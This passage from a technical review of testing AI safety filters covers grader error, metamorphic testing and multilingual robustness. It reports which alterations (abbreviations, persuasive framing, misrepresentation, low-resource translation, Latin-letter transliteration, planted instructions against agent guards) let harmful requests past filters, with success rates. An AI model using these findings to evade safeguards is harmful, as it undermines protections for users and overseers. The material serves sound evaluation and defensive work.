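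Human reviewers are the usual standard, but they disagree about partial answers. All five disagreements in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* concerned replies on which the three annotators had themselves split two to one. It helps to put partial answers in a third category. Kashif and colleagues found that 36 of 297 replies opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered, and they recommend recording such replies separately. A release gate can count partial answers, like filter replies that give no verdict, as failures in both deny and must-allow tests.

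Cost limits how many replies people can grade. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on human labels for 1,361 replies, while their automatic grader could score about 3,750 for less than a dollar. In practice, a model grades every reply and people check a sample. If a reply is in a cipher, someone has to decode it before a model or a person can grade it.

### Two graders, two sets of requests

*Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (Maiorano, 2026) reports results that depend on the grader. Maiorano tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash would refuse harmful requests with the nine-pattern filter in front of it switched off. There were 45 seed requests: 7 from the earlier study, 25 written to avoid the nine patterns and 13 in plain language. Altered versions and repeated runs brought the total to about 1,555 graded results. Phrase search graded 1,430 of them and gave a block rate of 0%. A model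 judge graded the other 125 and gave block rates between 56% and 100%, depending on the category of attack.

Maiorano concludes that Gemini refused many requests in words that the phrase search missed. That may well be true, but the phrase search and the judge scored different requests. The judge's 125 verdicts all concern rewrites that an automated attack called PAIR made from the 25 pattern-avoiding seeds. The difference in results could come from the rewriting, the grader or both.

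The 0% may also result from how the test recognized refusals. Maiorano took the list of refusal phrases from the earlier study, and the only phrase named in that study is "cannot help with that", the filter's own stock reply. If the test looked only for that phrase, then with the filter off, a refusal from Gemini would have counted only if it happened to use the same words. A reply such as "I'm unable to assist" would have counted as an answer.

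Maiorano presents the judge's verdicts as results for Gemini, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the judge scored Gemini's replies. PAIR rewrites a request over several rounds using the target's replies, and the target at that stage was a dummy server that repeats any request back. The files of rewrites have a field for the judge's verdict. Five rounds for 25 seeds give exactly 125 verdicts, whereas five runs of every rewrite against Gemini, as the study's protocol requires, would have given 625. The judge may therefore have scored the dummy server's replies. If so, "blocked" would mean only that the judge didn't consider an echoed request a successful attack, and the figures would not measure anything about Gemini.

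Even if the replies were Gemini's, the evidence would be weak. Gemini wrote the rewrites, was the target and judged the replies, and Maiorano acknowledges that Gemini may have favoured its own. The widths of the confidence intervals imply that one of the two 100% figures rests on ten verdicts from two seeds and the other on five verdicts from one seed. So the study supports neither a 0% nor a 56–100% refusal rate for Gemini. To compare the graders, Maiorano would have to run both on the same saved replies and have people label a sample.

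### Correcting for grader error

Human labels also make it possible to correct a block rate for the grader's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978. Let θ be the true block rate and p the share of requests that the grader marks as blocked. The grader recognises a share q₁ of true blocks and a share q₀ of true non-blocks. Its "blocked" verdicts consist of the true blocks it recognises and the non-blocks it gets wrong:

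p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), so θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the grader marks 80% of requests as blocked, and it correctly classifies 95% of true blocks and 90% of true non-blocks. The estimated true block rate is (0.80 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.70/0.85, or about 82%. In 1,000 requests, about 824 are true blocks. The grader correctly marks 782 of these as blocked and wrongly marks 18 of the 176 non-blocks as blocked, for a total of 800.

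The two rates come from replies that both people and the grader have labelled. If people call 200 replies blocked and the grader agrees on 190, q₁ is 95%. If people call another 200 not blocked and the grader agrees on 180, q₀ is 90%. With 1,000 graded requests and these 400 labels, the interval that Lee and colleagues propose runs from about 78% to 87%. With only 20 labels of each kind and the same agreement rates, it runs from about 74% to 100%, and grading more requests by machine can't make up for having few human labels.

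The calculation of q₁ also depends on how testers choose the sample. Suppose they label 100 of the 800 replies marked "blocked" and 100 of the 200 marked "not blocked", and find 98 true blocks in the first group and 20 in the second. Dividing 98 by 118 gives a q₁ of 83%, which is too low because the sample overrepresents the second group. Each labeled reply in the first group stands for eight replies and each in the second for two, so q₁ is 784/824, or 95%. The same weights give the true block rate directly, as 824 in 1,000. The formula is more useful for applying one sample's error rates to a later run.

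Those rates apply to new replies only if the grader makes the same mistakes on them. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), one judge graded two sets of 855 replies to the same tests, one set produced with a memory of earlier tasks and one without. It wrongly marked 112 safe replies as unsafe in the set with memory and 35 in the set without. A new filter, a new model or a move to live traffic can therefore require a new labelled sample. The formula also works badly with a weak grader, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If the grader recognises only 60% of each kind of reply, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in p by five.

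For a deny suite, where nearly every request should be blocked, reading the apparent failures is more useful than applying the correction. Suppose a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 requests and the grader has the error rates from the first example. The grader will mark about 59 requests as not blocked, of which 9 are real misses. People can read 59 replies in an afternoon and find those 9. The tenth miss is among the 941 requests that the grader marked as blocked, and finding it would take a second grader with different weaknesses or much more reading.

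## Encoded, reworded and role-play versions of a request

To test a filter on altered requests, a tester applies one specific change, such as encoding in a particular cipher, to every request in a seed set. The tester then checks that each altered version still asks for the same thing as the original, runs both versions through the filter and compares the verdicts.

Each change to a request needs an exact definition so that others can repeat it. Some changes are short programs that a tester can rerun at any time, such as one that capitalizes every letter. A language model that rewords requests may write something different each time, so the tester has to store its output and reuse it.

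Two programs meant to alter text in the same simple way can produce different results. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a small filter for Russian and English that they developed at HiveTraceLab and trained partly on text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The program that made the training examples converted a few Cyrillic letters differently from the program that made the test examples, and an early version of the filter missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in that test. After the developers aligned the two programs and rebalanced the training data, the released version missed 12.5%. Other things also changed between the two versions, so fixing the mismatch may explain only part of the improvement.

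### Mutation testing and metamorphic testing

In software engineering, "mutation testing" means changing the program rather than the tests. In the method that DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed in 1978, the tester puts small faults into a program and checks whether the existing tests detect them. The result measures how good the tests are.

A developer can do this with a filter too. Suppose the filter is a list of nine patterns, like the one in Maiorano's study. The developer deletes one pattern, runs the deny tests, restores the pattern and moves on to the next. If at least one deny test fails in seven of the nine runs, the suite detects 78% of the faults. The developer then checks why the other two deletions caused no failures. Either the suite contains no request that depends on the deleted pattern and needs one, or other patterns block the same requests.

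With a trained classifier, which has no patterns to delete, the developer can raise the threshold or swap in an older, weaker version and see how many deny tests fail. To check the must-allow tests, the developer can add a pattern that blocks too much and see how many of them fail.

Tests of safety filters more often change the request than the filter. This is closer to metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose answers are hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, the answer is hard to check directly. But if every connection works in both directions, the shortest route from A to C must be as long as the one from C to A. If the program gives two different lengths, at least one is wrong.

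A filter should give the same verdict to two requests with the same purpose. If the verdicts differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, and a filter that wrongly allows both versions of a harmful request still passes the test. Testers can avoid both problems because they usually know that the filter should block the original request.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, applied the method to filters for abuse, spam and pornography. Their annotators read 2,000 real messages and judged 1,476 of them toxic, including 121 that the writers seemed to have altered to get past a filter. From these they derived eleven changes, such as masking a letter or using a word that sounds like the original. They applied the changes to messages that commercial filters from Google, Baidu and Huawei had already flagged. With the most effective change, replacing words with abbreviations,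 83.9% of abusive messages got past Google's filter. These are older filters for offensive content, so the figures are weak evidence about current filters for dangerous requests, but the test design can be reused. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) applies it to text turned into pictures, and *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) to sound recordings.

### What each kind of change tests

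Ciphers, Morse code, letters from another alphabet, extra symbols and random capitals test whether a filter can read the text at all. A pattern list fails on most of these unless the system first converts the text to a standard form. When Wang, Huang and colleagues inserted special characters into abusive messages, none got past Baidu's filter and 2.2% got past Huawei's. When they inserted ordinary letters instead, 12.1% got past Baidu's and 56.2% past Huawei's. The researchers suggest that the filters strip out unusual characters first, as a Baidu patent describes. A filter can therefore pass a test with one kind of inserted character and fail a test with another.

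An encoded request that gets past the filter is dangerous only if the protected model can decode it. The tester can check this by giving the model harmless requests in the same encoding and seeing whether it answers them sensibly.

Rewording a request tests whether the filter's verdict depends on particular words. The tester uses synonyms or slang or changes the tone, but keeps the text ordinary and readable. Wang and colleagues point out that filters that look for statistically improbable text work only against attacks containing unreadable strings of characters, so they don't catch reworded requests.

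Role-play and persuasion test whether the filter can separate a request from the setting and reasons around it. The user makes the request part of a story, or adds an argument, an appeal to authority or a false explanation. The original words may all remain, so a pattern list can do well on these tests while a classifier that weighs the whole text can give too much weight to the harmless parts. A filter can also make the opposite mistake and treat any role-play as an attack.

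Combining several changes doesn't always make the test harder. The combinations that Wang, Huang and colleagues tried got 75.1% of abusive messages past Google's filter, fewer than abbreviations alone did. Testing one change at a time also lets the developer see what to fix.

### Whether the purpose survives

If an altered request no longer asks for harmful help, the filter is right to allow it, and counting this as a miss makes the filter look worse than it is. Reversible encodings are easy to check, because a program can decode each version and compare it with the original request. With rewording and role-play, somebody has to read both versions and decide whether full answers to them would give the same help.

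Wang, Huang and colleagues checked 100 altered messages for each of their eleven changes. Two annotators saw the messages one at a time in shuffled order, so they couldn't compare an altered message with its original. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the altered messages an average of 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for how plausible they were as messages from real users. The annotators agreed closely. However, a single average for all the changes can hide one that doesn't work. If ten of the changes averaged 4.7 for toxicity, the eleventh could average as little as 2.6. Testers should report the scores separately for each change.

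Rewording can also weaken an attack. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which presents a filter with several stages, used a language model to replace words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds each, to make them less similar to the attacks in the filter's database. Of the reworded prompts, 16.1% got past the database check, but only 1.4% got a harmful answer from the protected model, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts. The paper suggests that the rewording may have removed whatever made the attacks effective. If so, the lower figure isn't evidence that the filter handles rewording well.

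A model that refuses almost nothing can help testers check whether altering a request has damaged it, as Souly and colleagues showed with Dolphin. If the model gives a helpful answer to the seed but a useless one to the altered version, the change has damaged either the request or the model's ability to answer it. Whichever check they use, testers should decide which versions to keep before running the filter, because they may be too quick to find fault with a request once they know the filter missed it.

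### The same changes on harmless requests

A filter that blocked everything in Morse code would get a perfect score on harmful requests in Morse code. To catch this, testers have to apply the same changes to harmless requests.

Oblakov and colleagues tested their own filter on 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests, matched by topic, and applied eight changes to both groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that the filter blocked. If a filter's decisions did not depend on a request's purpose, it would block the same share of both groups, for a difference of zero.

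| Change | Harmful, blocked | Harmless, blocked | Difference | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9 | 5.3 | 90.6 | |
| All lower case | 95.4 | 3.3 | 92.1 | no |
| All capitals | 93.0 | 17.3 | 75.7 | no |
| Random capitals | 86.4 | 19.3 | 67.1 | yes |
| Inserted symbols | 90.1 | 8.4 | 81.7 | yes |
| Replaced symbols | 87.8 | 12.7 | 75.1 | yes |
| Latin letters | 91.9 | 13.1 | 78.8 | yes |
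| Wrong keyboard layout | 87.5 | 26.2 | 61.3 | yes |
| Informal rewrite | 69.3 | 10.7 | 58.6 | no |

The filter does no worse on harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout than on those with replaced symbols, but it blocks twice as many harmless requests when the layout is wrong. Capitals barely affect recall, but they more than triple the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks. With the informal rewrite, the filter's errors are mostly missed harmful requests, nearly a third of which get through.

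The 5.3% in the first row is the right baseline for these comparisons because it covers only the 450 unaltered harmless requests that have altered versions. The filter blocked only 1.6% of all 4,234 unaltered harmless requests in the test set, but most of those have no altered versions.

In the same developers' comparison of filters, Meta's Llama Guard 4 blocked 62% of the harmful requests in their original form and 84% of the altered versions. It also blocked 24% of the altered harmless requests, compared with 7% of the unaltered ones. The unaltered group contains thousands of other requests, which may account for some of the increase, but the most likely explanation is that the filter partly reacts to strange-looking text regardless of its meaning. Without harmless requests, the test would have suggested that obfuscation made attacks easier to detect.

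HiveTraceGuard-Pro did even worse on role-play. The developers set aside 156 replies to attacks, most of them jailbreaks, and tested the filter on them only once, after development had finished. The replies continued the role-play in character. The filter flagged 66 of the 85 harmful replies and 40 of the 71 harmless ones, a difference of only 21 percentage points. The harmless replies included 40 refusals, and the filter flagged 22 of them. It received each reply without the request, which makes the task harder. The training data should have helped, since 78 of the 84 role-play frames in one part of it appear with both harmful and harmless content.

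Over six rounds of adding training data and one change of training objective, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers repeatedly found that catching more obfuscated attacks meant blocking more obfuscated harmless requests, and vice versa. They couldn't tell whether the data or the size of the model caused this, because all their versions had 0.6 billion parameters. A larger filter in their comparison, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, blocked 5% of the altered harmless requests and missed 15% of the altered harmful ones, while HiveTraceGuard-Pro's rate was 13% for both errors. That suggests size may matter, but the two filters also had different training data.

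The developers produced these results themselves, and nobody outside the team has reproduced the comparison. They also wrote the main Russian test set and used it to make decisions during development, so their filter's scores on it may be too high. The filter caught 99.9% of the attacks in a separate Russian set, but at least 27.1% of that set overlaps with the filter's training data.

The last column of the table matters because a good result on a change that the developer used in training is weak evidence about other changes. When the developers removed the keyboard-layout examples from an earlier version's training data, its miss rate on that change rose from 35.7% to 62.6%. Wang, Huang and colleagues retrained a model on their altered messages, and afterwards no more than 5.9% of such messages got past it. Testers should keep a few changes out of the training data. A filter may do well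 or badly on those, as the results for the lower-case and informal versions show.

The filter under test also mustn't help to choose the harmless items. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) criticises a study of image filters for this. The study kept only images that the filter had already passed as safe and rewrote any prompt that caused a false alarm. It reported a false-positive rate of 0.4% or less on unaltered images, but the selection had already removed most of the errors.

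### Comparing each version with its original

Suppose a tester has 200 harmful seed requests and the filter blocks 190 of them. After a change, 24 of those 190 get through, while 4 of the 10 that the filter had missed are now blocked. The number blocked falls to 170.

| | Altered version blocked | Altered version allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed blocked | 166 | 24 | 190 |
| Seed allowed | 4 | 6 | 10 |
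| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Recall drops from 95% to 85%. In 172 pairs the verdict stayed the same, and these pairs don't show whether the change makes requests easier or harder to catch. That evidence comes from the 28 pairs with different verdicts. If the change had no overall effect on the block rate, each of the 28 would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4:

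p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of changed pairs, k is the smaller of the two counts, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. If the result is above 1, the tester sets it to 1. With n = 28 and k = 4:

p = 2 × (1 + 28 + 378 + 3,276 + 20,475) / 268,435,456 ≈ 0.00018

Chance alone would produce such a split about once in 5,600 tests, so the change almost certainly makes harmful requests harder for this filter to catch. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the drop in recall is 5 to 15 percentage points.

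Testers have to store both verdicts for each pair, because the totals of 190 and 170 aren't enough for this calculation. The totals would be the same if 20 requests changed from blocked to allowed and none changed the other way, which gives a p of about 0.000002, or if 30 changed from blocked to allowed and 10 changed the other way, which gives a p of about 0.002.

It also matters that the tester kept the 10 seeds that the filter missed. Wang, Huang and colleagues dropped such seeds, which left only 280 of 1,000 spam messages in the test of Baidu's filter. When a test uses only seeds that the filter blocked, a verdict can only change from blocked to allowed. If the filter's verdicts vary from run to run, some of these changes happen by chance, and no changes in the other direction offset them. A tester can measure this variation by running the unaltered seeds twice. Latif, Dailey and colleagues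 (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran the same chat model twice with the same settings on 436 harmful requests, and it gave unsafe answers to 3.9% in one run and 3.0% in the other.

The test treats the pairs as independent, but ten rewordings of one seed aren't ten independent pairs. The tester should therefore run a separate test for each change, with one version per seed. Running more tests raises the chance that at least one will give a low p by chance alone. With 20 independent tests of changes that have no effect and a limit of 0.05, at least one p would fall below the limit about 64% of the time. A simple correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. The result above is still well below that.

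A change can be harmful even when p is high. If 24 harmful requests became allowed and another 24 became blocked, the block rate wouldn't change and p would be 1. Someone should read the newly allowed requests before approving a release.

The same test works for harmless requests, where the error is a change from allowed to blocked. Sometimes the totals alone are enough to rule out chance. Going by the percentages in the table, HiveTraceGuard-Pro blocked about 24 of the 450 harmless requests in their original form and about 118 when they were typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Even in the least favourable case, where all 24 became allowed and 118 others became blocked, the difference is too large to be chance.

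### Twenty styles on seventeen systems

The SORRY-Bench refusal suite includes 20 styles for altering its requests. Six change the way the request is written, five add persuasion, four use ciphers and five are translations. Latif and colleagues applied all 20 to 17 systems, which gives 340 combinations. The systems are nine models plus four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with each Qwen3 size counted twice, once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off.

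The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that some of these systems fulfilled, according to SORRY-Bench's own model judge, so lower numbers are safer. The three middle columns are averages over the styles of each kind, excluding translation, and the last column is each system's highest percentage for any of the 20 styles.

| System | Plain | Writing style | Persuasion | Cipher | Worst style |
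|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 26.1 (slang) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 45.1 | 0.8 | 57.6 (logical appeal) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 47.9 | 0.8 | 58.5 (logical appeal) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1 | 24.1 | 82.8 | 1.4 | 91.5 (misrepresentation) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6 | 39.0 | 88.0 | 1.8 | 94.4 (misrepresentation) |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 83.0 | 87.7 | 97.1 | 6.9 | 98.0 (misrepresentation) |

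Persuasion had by far the largest effect on most of these systems. Qwen2.5-1.5B looked safer than any of the commercial models on plain requests because it fulfilled the smallest share of them, but it fulfilled more than four in five when the requests came with a persuasive argument. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with the same average for persuasive requests as for plain ones. Increases this large would also appear if the rewriting had made some requests milder, so persuasive versions need an especially careful check that they keep the original purpose.

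Low scores under ciphers don't establish that a model refused, as Latif and colleagues acknowledge. VibeThinker-1.5B, a small reasoning model, fulfilled 83% of plain harmful requests, so it is unlikely to have become cautious when it saw a cipher. Much more likely, it couldn't read the request or couldn't write a usable answer in the cipher. The scoring could also hide harmful answers, because Latif and colleagues ran every reply to an encoded request through a decoder before judging it. If a model understood the cipher and answered in plain English, the decoder turned that answer into nonsense, and the judge counted it as unfulfilled. Judging both the raw and the decoded reply would fix the scoring problem, and testing harmless requests in the same cipher would show whether the model can use it at all.

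The low cipher scores also distort averages over all 20 styles. GPT-5.5's overall average is 13.4%, below its 17.0% for plain requests, which wrongly suggests that altering the requests made the model safer. Claude Sonnet 5's average of 19.7% is close to its plain figure and hides the large effect of persuasion. Separate results for each kind of change are therefore more useful than one combined score. The result for the worst style is also informative, but picking the highest of 20 results always exaggerates a little. This could explain part of the 9-point increase for GPT-5.5, though not the 78-point increase for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

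The absolute rates of unsafe answers depend heavily on the judge. SORRY-Bench's judge rated 17.0% to 23.2% of the three commercial models' answers to plain requests as unsafe. A different judge, which looked for substantial harmful help, rated 3.4% to 5.5% as unsafe. The plain and altered results also may not come from the same settings, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

The audit tested the models' refusals rather than separate filters, although a commercial service may also apply its own filter. In another part of the study, Latif and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the 440 plain requests. The provider blocked 37 of them, and another 54 received empty responses.

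The results mainly help testers decide which changes to try first. Persuasion is a good first choice because many models answer most of the persuasive requests that the filter lets through. Testers can leave ciphers until later if the protected model can't use them, but the developer has to check this again with each new model.

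## Translated requests

Translation is harder to test than the other changes because it alters the vocabulary, the length and often the script along with the language. A poor translation can also change the meaning or make fluent text clumsy. If a filter blocks a request in English but allows it in Swahili, any of these differences could be the reason.

Early studies mostly measured models' own refusals. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating unsafe requests into languages with little training data raised their success rate against GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79% (recounted in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026). Souly and colleagues could not reproduce the 2023 paper's Scots Gaelic result, so the 79% probably overstates how much usable help people got. In 2024, Deng and colleagues published MultiJail, a set of 315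 requests in ten languages, and found that requests in languages with little training data were about three times as likely to draw harmful answers as requests in languages with plenty.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate 945 of MultiJail's translations for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), and 106 (11%) had noticeable problems. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", which a filter would be right to allow. Even a perfect translation can change how a request comes across, and the native speakers found a few requests that seemed less threatening or less specific in their own culture. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the differences that remained after accounting for each model's general safety and each language's overall difficulty. Bad translations therefore distort the results for particular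 requests much more than the averages.

Of the 61 model configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. But separate filters usually work better in English, and *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) reports that 20 of them did consistently worse in Southeast Asian languages.

### Controls for a translation test

In back-translation, a second translator turns the text back into English and the tester compares the result with the original. This catches missing or altered content even if nobody on the team reads the language. But the second translator may unknowingly correct a mistake or add one, and only a native speaker can rule out clumsy wording or a change of tone.

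A placebo is a version of the request with a trivial change, such as an extra space. It measures how often the filter's verdict changes when it shouldn't. Rewording the request in English shows whether rewording alone has the same effect as translation. The tester also has to translate harmless requests, for the same reason as with ciphers.

Tests of the whole system also need to check whether replies that give no help are refusals. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of African languages, found many that gave no help only because they were garbled or incomplete. Counting these as refusals makes the system look safer than it is.

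Testers can avoid translation by writing requests directly in each language. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for the 13 language settings of *BabelSafe*, arguing that machine translation often loses local expressions and meanings that matter for safety. But requests written this way differ between languages, so testers can't compare two versions of the same request.

### The same tool calls with requests in five languages

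*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, by Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) of the company Kontext, is the most carefully controlled test so far. It concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. A guard is a safety filter that checks each tool call before it runs. The users' requests are ordinary errands, such as finding a hotel in Paris, and the danger comes mainly from instructions that an attacker has planted in web pages, files or messages that the agent reads.

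The test has 58 user requests and 1,220 tool calls, of which 352 are unsafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the user requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left everything else in English, so the correct verdict on each tool call stayed the same. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the translations. A program checked that file names, dates and amounts were preserved, and two other models compared each version with the original, one by translating it back into English. The team could read German and Turkish but not Swahili or Amharic. The checks found four faulty Amharic versions, including one that asked for "lunch or dinner" instead of both, and the team corrected them.

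The placebo added a space at the end and removed double spaces. One guard, GLM 5.2, changed 6.6% of its verdicts when the request was in German, but it also changed 6.1% under the placebo, so German had almost no effect. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts on Swahili requests, the most of any guard, and only 1.6% under the placebo.

The translation results cover 77 combinations of guard and language, drawn from 16 guards, one of them in two copies. In 39 of these combinations, recall or the false-positive rate changed by a statistically significant amount. Chance alone would produce at most seven or eight such changes. The authors acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because many tool calls belong to the same request, but this is unlikely to explain so large an excess.

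The table shows the ten guards that changed most. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate. The English column shows percentages, and the other columns show changes in percentage points.

| Guard | English | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7 / 33.8 | 0.0 / +4.7 | −0.6 / +0.1 | +0.3 / +4.1 | +0.3 / −0.8 | +1.7 / +5.0 |
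| Gemma 4 26B | 100 / 34.2 | 0.0 / +1.1 | 0.0 / +0.6 | 0.0 / +2.9 | not run | not run |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.9 / 27.3 | +0.1 / +1.8 | −0.7 / +1.0 | +1.8 / +1.4 | not run | not run |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100 / 30.3 | 0.0 / +0.3 | 0.0 / +0.2 | 0.0 / +2.0 | 0.0 / +0.8 | 0.0 / +2.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0 / 17.2 | −3.1 / −0.7 | −4.5 / −1.2 | −4.3 / −0.6 | −3.7 / −1.0 | −7.4 / −1.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86.4 / 26.2 | +0.6 / +0.6 | +0.6 / +0.2 | −1.1 / −0.2 | −3.1 / +0.6 | +1.4 / +2.5 |
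| Safiron 8B | 41.2 / 18.3 | −0.6 / +0.5 | −1.4 / 0.0 | −3.4 / +0.2 | −2.8 / −0.5 | −3.1 / −0.6 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 89.2 / 7.1 | −2.6 / +3.6 | −0.9 / +1.0 | −3.1 / +2.8 | −0.6 / −2.2 | +0.3 / +1.8 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 91.8 / 43.8 | −0.9 / −7.6 | +2.3 / −5.4 | −1.4 / −3.8 | −0.6 / −5.3 | +1.7 / −3.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 77.3 / 29.8 | −2.0 / +0.3 | −0.6 / −2.2 | −1.7 / −1.6 | +1.7 / +2.5 | +1.7 / +1.3 |

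Scores for the other six guards, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, changed by 1.5 points or less on both measures in every language they were tested in. A second copy of Gemma 4 26B, which the team ran itself, blocked harmless steps 3.6 points more often on Amharic requests.

Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had significant losses of recall, while the larger open guards mostly blocked more harmless steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe this as a trend with size, but strictness could explain it just as well. All the guards with 12 billion parameters or more caught over 90% of the attacks in English. Most of the open ones also blocked about a third of the harmless steps, a strictness that gave them a wide margin before they would start to miss attacks. The guards that lost recall had all caught less than 90% in English. AgentDoG and Qwen 3.5 4B, which are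 small but very strict, lost no recall.

Translating requests into rarer languages changed more verdicts. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters, French requests changed 1.5 percentage points more verdicts than the placebo did, and Amharic requests changed 4.4 points more. Rewording in English had less effect than translation on every guard whose verdicts changed noticeably. However, long, polite English lowered Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's false-positive rate by 4.8 points, more than any translation changed it, so a translation that was more polite than the original could shift the results through its tone alone.

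Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five languages. When the researchers removed the user's request, its verdicts still matched in all 3,660 comparisons, so it could evidently judge these tool calls from the rest of the record. The matching verdicts therefore aren't evidence that it understands the five languages equally well.

### Why the errors go in different directions

Translating requests can shift all of a filter's scores while its threshold stays the same. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), measured such a shift inside three chat models. In languages with little training data, the models' activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the harmful requests scored lower than in well-resourced languages. The models refused 43.9% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages,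 compared with 87.9% in the well-resourced ones. If a filter's scores fall in the same way, a threshold chosen on English text will miss more attacks.

Scores can also rise, which makes the filter block more harmless requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual filter, describes a "script-to-label shortcut", in which a non-Latin script is enough to make a text look unsafe. Whether scores rise or fall, a separate threshold for the language may help. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the target language often improved their threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap more than in English, no threshold will restore the English results, and the filter needs better training data.

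Between them, the guards' results fit all three patterns. Nemotron Nano 9B blocked fewer harmful and harmless requests in every language, as it would if its scores had fallen. The 30-billion-parameter Nemotron blocked more of both in Amharic. TS-Guard blocked more harmless requests and missed more harmful ones in German and Turkish.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest another cause for some of the changes. Agents write notes as they work, and these often repeat the request in English. Several guards changed more verdicts when the notes did this, perhaps because the notes no longer seemed to match the translated request. This explanation is tentative, because the researchers had predicted the opposite and found the pattern afterwards. The pattern may also be partly a product of the test, since an agent working for a Turkish speaker might write its notes in Turkish.

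The average shifts can understate the problem for speakers of these languages because the errors cluster in certain tasks. On a request for the highest-rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps in English and 92% in Turkish. A Turkish speaker would find that some tasks work normally and others hardly work at all. Guards can also miss more attacks, which puts the person who made a harmless request at risk. Nemotron Nano 9B missed 46% of attacks when the request was in English and 53% when it was in Amharic. A chat filter that misses harmful requests in one language creates a wider risk, because anyone with a translation program can use that language.

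Making a filter stricter for a language it handles poorly is only a partial remedy because, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, it also blocks more of that language's speakers.

### Mixed languages and Latin letters

All of these tests used formal translations, but many people type their language in Latin letters or mix it with English. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) tested filters on both kinds of writing in Bangla. They started with 1,351 harmful and 698 harmless requests in Bangla script and made two other versions of each, one in Latin letters and one in which a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each of three filters blocked, followed by the percentage of harmless ones.

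| Filter | Bangla script | Mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7 / 1.0 | 39.9 / 1.0 | 48.2 / 19.8 |
| PolyGuard | 67.3 / 2.3 | 64.8 / 2.4 | 39.6 / 5.6 |
| IndicGuard | 69.7 / 10.6 | 67.7 / 9.9 | 37.1 / 4.7 |

Mixing made little difference, but PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many harmful requests when the text was in Latin letters. Llama Guard 3 caught slightly more of them, but it also blocked a fifth of the harmless ones. The harmful group includes insults that don't ask for any help, which some filters aren't meant to block. The drop in detection was just as clear for the most dangerous requests, where PolyGuard's recall fell from 83.8% to 55.5%.

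Training on formal text didn't solve the problem either. Kabir and colleagues trained a filter to sort requests into four levels of harm. When they trained it only on Bangla script, it was right 88.5% of the time on that script but 43.3% on Latin letters. Training it on all three forms raised its accuracy on Latin letters to 85.9%.

These figures may not hold for real users. A program produced the altered versions, nobody checked them by hand, and Bangla in Latin letters has no standard spelling. Most of the harmless requests were product complaints built from templates, which are probably easier to recognise than ordinary conversation.

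Results for other languages and filters differ. *PolyGuard* (2025), which introduced the filter of that name, reports that mixing languages considerably lowered the score of every tested filter except Llama Guard 3. For Urdu, *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) found that models' verdicts were more stable on Latin letters and mixed text than on Urdu script. That comparison is much weaker evidence than the Bangla test because it used a different dataset for each form, and one dataset had labels for emotion instead of harm. Still, a developer can't predict the result for one form of a language from the result for another, so each form that users write has to be tested.

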